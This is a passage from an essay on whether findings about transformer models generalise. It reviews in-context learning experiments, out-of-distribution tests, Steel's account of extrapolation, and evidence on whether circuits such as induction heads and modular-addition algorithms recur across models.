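The best-known claim to be applied beyond what was tested came from a controlled experiment of this kind. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) of Google DeepMind studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their main network was a decoder with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the GPT-2 that Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned.

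The network trained on numbers, not text. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of one function, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Every sequence used a new function from one or two of these classes:

- dense linear functions, which depend on all 20 inputs
- sparse linear functions, which depend on only a few of the 20, usually two
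- small two-layer neural networks with random weights
- waves, meaning cosine curves of one input with different heights and frequencies

When half the training functions were dense and half sparse, the network predicted each kind about as well as a network trained only on that kind. Earlier work had found that those specialised networks were close to the statistical optimum. The mixed network could therefore identify the kind of function from the prompt with almost no loss of accuracy.

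A network trained on lines and waves likewise fitted new lines and new waves. When given a weighted sum of the two, it made reasonable predictions if either the line or the wave dominated, but erratic ones if both contributed substantially. Similarly, it fitted waves with fairly rare frequencies but failed on waves much slower or faster than nearly all those in training. Fewer than one in ten million training waves had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

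Yadlowsky and colleagues worded their findings with some care. "In the regimes studied", they report "limited evidence" that in-context learning generalises beyond the pretraining data. They call it an open question whether the results carry over to language, where nobody knows quite what a "function class" or a sum of two tasks would be. They also tried to train a version that represented numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but it barely learned. Their abstract is looser, since it speaks of "failure modes of transformers" without mentioning the size of the network. An abstract with nearly the same wording has an even broader title, *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?*

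The press dropped the remaining qualifications. Business Insider reported that Google researchers had found that transformers are not very good at generalising, and that the race to build human-level AI seemed to have suffered a major blow. Basic Thinking ran an even more extreme headline, *Artificial intelligence is not intelligent at all say researchers*.

Business Insider also collected replies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that the paper "isn't even about LLMs", although he was glad that it had led people to accept the limits of LLMs. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought it was now clear that transformers will not lead to human-level intelligence. Jim Fan of Nvidia asked why anyone was surprised. He argued that machine learning always needs training data that cover the test, and that language models work so well because their data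 cover almost every text task people care about.

Narayanan's objection defeats the headlines, because a network that has never processed a sentence can't show what ChatGPT does with an unfamiliar request. Fan's reply is a plausible explanation of the failure, but it is hard to test on large models. When the training data is secret, no result would count against the explanation, because one can always suppose that the data covered the tasks a model succeeds at and didn't cover the ones it fails. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it, an argument he traces back to 1998. It is hard to test for the same reason. For example, the open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026 had no published solution to copy, but a defender of the argument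 can answer that every step resembled something in the data.

### The same architecture with different training

Small experiments can do better, because the experimenter can change the training data and see whether the failure goes away. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for sums of waves. Two networks based on GPT-2 trained on sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One also trained on sums of sin x and sin 2x, and the other on sin 3x, so that both trained on the same number of function classes.

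The team then tested both networks on sums of all four curves, which were in neither network's training data. With more than 30 examples in the prompt, the network trained without any sums had an average squared error of 0.184, about half that of random guessing. The network trained on one kind of sum had an error of 0.0007. The failure also appeared in a much larger model, Llama 3, when the team fine-tuned it on functions without sums, so pretraining on text didn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the kind of failure Yadlowsky had found and showed that a modest change in the training data largely removes it.

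Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the training more gradually. Each task was a linear function whose ten coefficients correspond to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained GPT-2-style networks only on points within a certain angle of a fixed point and tested them on the rest of the sphere. When that angle was below about 120°, the networks did well only inside the training region. When it was larger, they did about equally well everywhere, even on points almost opposite the fixed one.

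This is less of a leap than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a region of 120° already covers about 94% of the sphere. Still, the architecture was the same above and below the threshold, so the architecture alone can't have caused the failures below it.

Goddard and colleagues point out that the statistically optimal predictor for a restricted set of training tasks gives every other task a probability of zero, so it cannot generalise to them. The same reasoning applies to Yadlowsky's experiment, since an ideal statistician who knew that every function was either a line or a wave would never predict the sum of a line and a wave. A perfect learner of the training task would therefore have failed where Yadlowsky's network did, so the failure is poor evidence of a weakness peculiar to transformers.

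### A rule with one line missing

A stronger version of the claim is that transformers can only interpolate, that is, predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026) tested this with a task on which interpolation must fail.

The data are rows of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and the last cell counts as a neighbour of the first. Rule 150 generates each row from the one before. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This is parity for three digits, so a table of eight patterns and their outputs defines the whole rule.

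Gray hid the output of one pattern, such as 011, whose correct output is 0. Wherever the pattern occurred, in any row, the training loss ignored the network's prediction. The other seven patterns give misleading hints:

| Digits that differ from 011 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 001, 010, 111 | 1 |
| Two | 000, 101, 110 | 0 |
| Three | 100 | 1 |

Suppose each known pattern votes for its own output, with a weight w_d that depends on the number d of differing digits and never increases with d. The votes for the correct output minus the votes for the wrong one are

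3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can't be positive, because w₁ is at least as large as w₂. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

The transformer could still learn the hidden output indirectly. It predicted four rows in succession, each from its own prediction of the row before, so a wrong output for 011 would cause mistakes in the next row, in cells that counted towards the loss. Gray checked with an equation solver that the training data contain enough information to work out the hidden outputs. Two predicted rows always determined them, but one never did.

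Gray trained two-layer transformers with ten seeds for each hidden pattern and counted a run as successful if it got at least 70% of the hidden cells right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all with one of two patterns hidden. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes with each of the other six patterns hidden, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten seeds succeeded for four of these patterns, but only three did for the fifth and four for the sixth. The often-repeated figure of 47 out of 60 therefore applies to longer training and to six of the eight patterns. The best runs reached 100%, and in two of those Gray confirmed that the network computed the three-digit parity.

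During training, the program passed the network's predictions to the next step as probabilities, without rounding them to 0 or 1. On a related rule with wider neighbourhoods, all ten seeds succeeded this way, compared with one in ten when the program rounded.

Language models don't train like this, so Gray added a second task with ordinary next-token training. A small transformer learned to identify two operations from the numbers they had produced, with one of the 49 possible pairs missing from its training. It averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, while the best interpolation method averaged 4.3%. However, there is no proof that interpolation must fail on this task.

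Gray acknowledges that the networks were tiny, the tasks were artificial, the proof covers only Rule 150, and many seeds failed. The result is about what transformers can do in principle, and Gray does not claim that any particular language model does it.

The experiment refutes the general claim that no transformer can learn an output except by its similarity to training examples. It does not refute the claim that large language models mostly interpolate, or the reports of failure on sums of functions and on longer strings.

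Gray's result doesn't contradict the claim that transformers fail on OOD inputs. The training and test rows came from the same distribution, and 011 was equally common in both. The network received 011 as an input during training but wasn't given the answer for it. "Rules They've Never Seen" therefore also overstates the result, because the network was trained directly on seven of the eight patterns and indirectly on the eighth.

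### One model, several tests

Even when a shift is real and the model is large, the result of one test may be a poor guide to the results of others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this with two families of language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on an inference task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with at most 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset. They then tested it on that dataset and seven others.

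The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
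| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B seems to generalise well to new sources if tested only on MNLI, but not at all if tested only on PAWS, which contains pairs like "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A researcher couldn't safely extend either result to transformers in general, since OLMo 2 is also a transformer and does much better than chance on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that improves on one OOD test tends to improve on another. A simple correlation would mislead, because a model that gets better at the task as a whole usually improves on every test. So they measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and removed the part that its score on the training source predicts:

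e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t^in)

Here s_t^d is the score on OOD test d at checkpoint t, s_t^in is the score on the training source at the same checkpoint, and f^d is a curve fitted to predict one from the other. The remainder e_t^d is positive when the model does better on test d than expected. The partial correlation between two tests is then

ρ^(d₁,d₂) = corr(e^(d₁), e^(d₂))

The sign of these correlations depended on the model, so scores on the same two tests could rise and fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. If tests of generalisation all measured one underlying ability, the correlations should all be positive. The pattern was no clearer in larger models or with either training dataset. In the version published in July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues add a third family, SmolLM, and reach the same conclusion.

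The correlations are weaker evidence than the table. They describe fluctuations within short fine-tuning runs, and some of those fluctuations may be noise, which can produce positive or negative correlations. The study also covers only inference tasks. The team could not determine whether the test questions appeared in the models' pretraining data. OLMo 2's training data are public, which makes it possible to check whether a test is OOD, but searching them proved harder than expected.

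### A claim of the right size

"Transformers cannot generalise beyond their training data" names no model, no training, no kind of shift and no measure of success. A version that matches Yadlowsky's experiment would be:

A 12-layer decoder with 9.5 million parameters was trained from scratch on about a billion sequences of points, half from straight lines and half from cosine waves. Judging by plots of its predictions, it did not fit weighted sums of a line and a wave when both contributed substantially.

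Other researchers can see from each part of the sentence what they could change. Zhang and colleagues changed the training and got a different result for a similar shift. Someone else could change the architecture and train a recurrent network on the same sequences. The last phrase also shows a weakness that the broad version leaves out, which is that the evidence for this failure is a set of plotted curves. A repeat should therefore report the average error over many sums.

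An obvious objection is that claims this narrow are of little use. Hardly anyone needs to know how a tiny network handles sums of lines and waves. People read such research to learn about the models they use, and researchers who only described their own experiments would never predict anything.

Research should aim at general claims, as the objection says, and a paper can state one as a hypothesis next to the bounded result, with the reason for believing it. Yadlowsky and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the training data than on a built-in ability to generalise. That hypothesis is broad, and others could test it by checking whether wider coverage removes the failure, as it should if the hypothesis is right. The experiments with one added sum and with wider regions of a sphere both supported it. If transformers could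 not generalise, the extra training would have made no difference outside the functions it covered, but it did.

Bounded claims are also more useful for choosing a model. A company that wants to detect contradictions in scientific texts is helped more by the SciTail scores than by the statement that transformers generalise badly. On SciTail, OPT 30B scored 16 percentage points higher than OLMo 2 32B after the same 128 training examples, although OLMo 2 did better on most of the other tests.

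## Do mechanisms found in one model recur in others, and would that justify extrapolating?

A score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. Two models might both do no better than chance on PAWS for unrelated reasons, in which case their failures would be weak evidence that a third model would fail. If researchers found the circuit that causes the failure in one model, and then found the same circuit in another, they would have a reason to expect the same failure there. In Norton's terms, the shared mechanism would be the fact that justifies the induction.

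This works only if mechanisms do recur, and if researchers can recognise one in a new model without first taking the whole model apart.

### Rats, mice and people

Biologists face the same problem when they use animals to learn about people. In his 2008 book "Across the Boundaries", the philosopher Daniel Steel calls it extrapolation, extending a causal claim from a studied population to a target population that may differ in relevant ways. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. Researchers cannot ethically test aflatoxins on people, so they need another way to tell whether people respond more like rats or mice.

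The easiest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless someone knows of a relevant difference. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because we then know of no differences. By this standard, someone who had never looked at Kimi K3's design could more easily justify extending a finding about GPT-2 to it than someone who knew about its linear-attention layers.

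A stricter policy is to extrapolate from rats to people only if the same mechanism operates in both. But researchers seem to need detailed knowledge of the mechanism in people to establish that, and with that knowledge they would no longer need to study rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, step by step. They then compare only the stages where the species are likely to differ in a way that affects the result. They can often compare a late stage instead of many earlier ones, since an early difference matters only if it changes what happens later.

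The first phase of aflatoxin metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in a dish also develop the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide to humans than mice are.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle, because each comparison relied on human data, which made the rat study redundant. This seems too strong. As they note, some of the human evidence came from blood samples and not from patients, so it couldn't show on its own that aflatoxins cause cancer in people. The rat study was still needed to establish the link to cancer, which the human samples gave some reason to extend to people.

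Their other objections are harder to answer. People often misunderstand mechanisms, or miss one that matters. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. Howick and colleagues still think knowledge of mechanisms can help, often as a warning that a result may not carry over.

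In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, Russo (2009) adds that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so the target may work differently even if a causal claim turns out to be true of it.

Neural networks are easier to study than people in one respect, because anyone with a model's weights can inspect any stage of its computation and switch off any part. For open models, the circular problem of having to study a model before we can justify extrapolating to it is therefore mostly one of effort. Checking one attention head in a trillion-parameter model takes little work, though nobody can currently explain the whole model. But outsiders can't check even one stage of a closed model, and nobody can check a model that doesn't exist yet.

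### What makes two circuits the same?

The best-studied circuit in language models continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Daphne Barrington" and later ends with "Daphne". Two kinds of attention head then work together to predict the next word:

1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and records what it finds. The vector at "Barrington" now includes the information that "Daphne" came before.
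2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "Daphne" attends to positions that record a preceding "Daphne". It finds "Barrington" and makes that the more probable next word.

Altabaa's one-hop induction task requires just this kind of lookup.

If someone reports that head 5 in layer 6 of a model is an induction head, nobody should expect head 5 to do the same job elsewhere. The heads in a layer have no natural order, so their numbers are arbitrary. Trott proposes five respects in which a circuit might correspond to one in another model, and calls them axes:

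| Axis | Question | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does it do the same job? | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | Does it appear at a similar point in training? | Yes, the course of development is similar |
| Positional | Is it at a similar depth? | Yes, relative to the number of layers |
| Relational | Does it connect to other parts in the same way? | Yes, it works with a previous-token head |
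| Configurational | Do its weights have a similar geometric arrangement? | Unknown |

The relational match is partly a matter of definition, because a head that didn't work with a previous-token head would not count as part of an induction circuit. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott says he knows of no research on induction heads along the last axis. He thinks only a functional match is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same, though matches on the other axes strengthen the case.

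Whether two heads appear to do the same job can depend on how thoroughly someone tests them. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is food. They found candidates in both the 14-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models.

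They then moved the clue further away by inserting words such as "kind of", or used a verb as the clue instead of an adjective. The heads in the small model performed poorly after these changes, while several in the larger model still detected the clue. If only the original sentences had been tested, the heads in the two models would have seemed to be the same mechanism.

### Regular timing, irregular places

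Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which are simple enough to expect in almost any transformer. He used the 36 small Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and calculated, for every head h,

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i−1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A_h(i, i−1) is the share of token i's attention that head h gives to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

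In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had processed about two billion tokens. A single curve predicting each model's highest score from the training step alone explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, the heads tended to appear slightly earlier, develop faster and reach higher scores.

Their positions were less regular. In the smallest model, which has six layers, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Depth varied even more across model sizes, although the heads were somewhat concentrated in the middle layers.

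Trott also correlated the models' developmental curves and found an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise to a plateau will correlate strongly, so the similar timing of the rise is better evidence than these correlations.

The experiment is a deliberately easy test because all 36 models have the same basic design and were trained on the same data. It shows that the mechanism recurs across seeds and sizes, but it doesn't test whether the mechanism recurs across architectures. Trott measured only where the heads attend and didn't switch them off to find out what they contribute to the models' predictions.

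### Do networks converge?

The universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that, if the strongest version were true, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for those features in every vision model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

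Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality. Weak universality means that networks arrive at the same algorithms or patterns of computation, possibly with different internal representations. Strong universality means that the representations converge. They find better support for the weak version and call the evidence for the strong version fragile.

The best-known form of the strong version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

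A common test uses pictures with captions. For each picture i, the tester finds the k pictures whose vectors are nearest in a vision model, and the k captions nearest to its own caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

mutual k-NN = (1/N) Σ_i |V_i ∩ L_i| / k

With N = 1,024 pictures and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 1% (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more closely with vision models.

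Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of such a trend can come from the measurement. Some similarity measures compare the overall layout of two sets of vectors, and their scores rise with the width of the networks even when the vectors are unrelated. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

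To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, repeated the procedure, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The similarity in overall layout largely disappeared. The overlap in nearest neighbours remained, although the distances to those neighbours did not match. The networks are therefore alike to some extent in which items they place close together, but not in how they arrange the whole set.

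It is less clear whether the agreement still grows as language models improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend weakens for recent models. It also illustrates how a vision model and a language model can disagree. For a picture of a car, the vision model may pick out another car in the same pose, while the language model picks the caption of a car of the same make in any pose.

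Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a vision model. They found that the captions affected how strongly a language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with its agreement with the vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, 0.66 with detailed captions by human writers, and 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a set of mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

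Agreement between vision and language models is also modest. With the Wikipedia captions, the best-matching pair of layers from a vision model and Qwen3-8B shared 14% of their neighbours, while two language models shared about 50%.

Two papers from October 2026 disagree about the effects of further scaling. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become.

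*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that convergence can happen in JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which learn to predict the representation of one view of something from another view. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training pairs in both relate the same states of that world, then the separately trained solutions are identical apart from a rotation. An encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision better than did language models 660 times its size, trained on over 100 times as much data. As with the reversal curse, the training objective seems to matter a lot.

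These results offer limited help in extending a finding from one architecture to another. The vision and language models that Herbst and colleagues compared are all transformers, so their agreement might not extend to other designs. Two networks can also both represent two pictures as similar but compute that similarity in different ways.

### Features in Mamba and Pythia

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared different architectures directly. They took one vector per token from the middle of Mamba-130m, a state-space model, and from the middle of Pythia-70m, a transformer, and broke each vector down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector h from a few entries of a large dictionary:

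h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero

Each column of D is a "feature". Ideally, it is active only for one kind of content, such as dates. Nagaraj and colleagues ran ten million tokens of Wikipedia through both models. For each Mamba feature m, they looked for the Pythia feature p with the highest Jaccard similarity:

J(m, p) = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

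They report that 99.98% of the Mamba features align strongly with a Pythia feature, and take this as preliminary support for universality. But "strongly" means only that J is above 0.35, a threshold they chose after looking at the results. Each of the 12,288 Mamba features had a best match with J between 0.234 and 0.411. Two features that are active equally often and have a J of 0.411 are each active on only about 58% of the tokens where the other is.

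The score expected by chance depends on how often features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would have a J of about 0.005, so 0.35 would be a close match. If each were active on half of all tokens, J would be about 0.33 by chance, and 0.35 would be barely higher. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such baseline, and suggest comparing random pairs of features to get one.

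The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Each Mamba feature therefore had many candidates to match, which tends to raise the best score. The smaller dictionary may also have forced unrelated content into one feature. One Mamba feature was active for slashes in web addresses, hyphens in "K-12" and some foreign words in capitals, while its closest match in Pythia was active only after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory causes this mixing, but the small dictionary could equally be the cause, as they partly concede.

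An earlier study of circuits, "Towards Universality" (2024) by Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and colleagues, gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. It found that Mamba has induction circuits structured like those in transformers. The one systematic difference was that Mamba wrote information about a token into its state at the next position. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't literally have an induction head, but it can still look up what followed a token the last time it appeared.

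### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known evidence against universality comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Small networks often learn to place the numbers around a circle. With p numbers, the number a gets the angle

θ_a = 2πka / p

where k is a whole number that determines how many times the sequence goes round the circle. In "The Clock and the Pizza" (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar one-layer transformers then continue in at least two ways.

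The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. To do so, the network multiplies coordinates, as in the identity

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. On a clock face, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 both equal 2, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line through 7 and 1. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. A network can deal with such pairs by using several values of k, because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

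Although all the networks were trained on the same data, those with ordinary learned attention tended to use the Clock algorithm, and those that gave every token equal attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm. Small changes to the settings or the starting weights could also change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several at once.

Both algorithms can get every sum right, so you can't tell from accuracy which one a network uses. Russo raised this possibility for populations. The Pizza's signal from each circle, unlike the Clock's, gets weaker as the two numbers approach opposite sides. Someone who had studied only a Clock network would therefore wrongly predict how confident a Pizza network is.

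Later work found more in common between such networks. In "Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks" (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that transformers and simple feed-forward networks all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, for example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Either remainder alone would leave several candidates. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, and several circles together determine it.

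The two papers can both be right, because the networks combine circles in the same way but can differ in what they do with each one. The shared description predicts that the number of circles needs to grow only with the logarithm of p, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed for several kinds of network. But it doesn't predict which sums will give a weak signal, because that depends on how the network uses each circle.

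Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had reached a similar conclusion in "A Toy Model of Universality" (2023), which covers a wider class of mathematical operations. They could describe the whole family of circuits that their networks learned, but each network learned an arbitrary selection from that family, in an arbitrary order.

### Similar before the decision, different after it

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the point at which large language models stop resembling each other. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main comparisons cover all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

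For each problem, they recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt in every layer. They compared these vectors with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's vector for one problem, and Y holds the other model's vectors for the same problems. Each model's average vector has been subtracted from its rows. The double bars mean the overall size of a matrix. CKA is 1 if the two sets of vectors have the same layout apart from rotation and scale.

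Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently. They expect findings about early circuits, such as induction heads, to carry over to other models, but not findings about late reasoning circuits.

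The study compared vectors, though, not circuits, and two networks can use the same algorithm with different representations, as weak universality allows. The last layers also prepare a token from each model's own vocabulary, so they might differ even between models that use the same algorithm. Elsewhere in the paper, Usama and Chang report a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for everything after the decision point.

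Similarity didn't go with success either. The models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics.

Shared information may also play little part in a model's answers. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its vectors was right about other models 66% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. When Usama and Chang removed the corresponding information from a model's vectors, 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test.

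### More alike before training

Networks with random weights, which can't solve any of the problems, had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. A high CKA score therefore can't by itself be evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

Part of the explanation may be the effect of width that Gröger and colleagues described. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d independent entries each, CKA is about

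d / (n + d)

With 800 problems and 3,200 entries, a realistic width for a model with a few billion parameters, this is 0.8. The entries of real vectors depend on each other, which lowers the figure by different amounts in trained and untrained networks, so raw scores for the two are hard to compare.

Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the shared-neighbour measure gave the same order. Untrained networks shared 59% of their nearest neighbours and trained networks shared 44%, while unrelated vectors would share less than 1%. A likely reason is that similar prompts stay similar in any network that mixes their tokens in roughly the same way, even at random. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the transformer design and conclude that training makes models less similar.

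This doesn't refute the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that larger trained models resemble each other more than smaller trained ones do. But to show that two models converged through learning, researchers have to show that their similarity score is higher than it was before training.

Usama and Chang also suggest that findings may not carry over between types of attention. They switched off single heads in six models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. Switching off the most important head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models they list as having classic multi-head attention, but 20% in the two with grouped-query attention.

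Six models are too few to show that attention type affects the scores. If it made no difference, the two grouped-query models would still have the two lowest scores one time in 15, or about 7%, so even a perfect split between the two groups can't reach the usual 5% significance level. The models also differ in developer, training data and number of heads, and two of the other four are from the Qwen family.

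The labels are a more serious problem. According to Alibaba's model cards, both of those Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, and according to Google's report on the first Gemma models, all the heads in the 2-billion-parameter version share a single set of keys and values. SmolLM2 is therefore the only one of the six models with classic multi-head attention, so the comparison provides no real evidence about attention types.

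### Which mechanisms recur?

We have the most reason to expect a mechanism to recur if it is simple and helps directly with the training task. Almost any model of text predicts better if it knows the previous token and, because texts repeat themselves, if it can look up what followed a word last time. Training therefore favours both abilities whatever the architecture. Trott makes a related point, that induction heads work on the tokens themselves and not on a concept that researchers defined in advance.

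The claim is weaker when several mechanisms perform the task equally well, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. It is weakest for details that don't affect performance, such as an attention head's index within its layer.

It also depends on how someone describes the mechanism. Here are three descriptions of the same circuit:

| Description | Where it is likely to hold | What it helps to predict |
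|---|---|---|
| Head 5 in layer 6 is an induction head | One model instance | What happens if someone removes that head |
| An attention head uses the output of an earlier previous-token head | Many transformers | Which kinds of head to look for, and in what order |
| The network looks up what followed the current token last time | Many language models, including Mamba | Better predictions when text repeats |

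A more abstract description of a mechanism fits more models but is less useful for predicting their behaviour. For example, both a transformer and a state-space model might find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Knowing this doesn't tell us how well either will perform when the earlier occurrence is thousands of tokens back, which depends on details such as positional encoding or the size of the recurrent state. Claims about what an architecture can't do usually concern such cases, so a mechanism that two models share only in the abstract is a poor reason to expect them to fail at the same point.

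Steel's method suggests a practical compromise. Suppose researchers want to know whether GPT-2's difficulty in finding the last of several occurrences extends to a model with rotary encoding. They would first establish which step goes wrong in GPT-2. If its attention spreads over all the occurrences instead of settling on the last one, they could check whether the same thing happens in the other model as the strings get longer. This is the step that positional encoding, the most obvious relevant difference between the two models, would affect. Anyone with the weights could easily run the check, and finding the same failure would be a better reason to extend the finding than the fact that both models are transformers.
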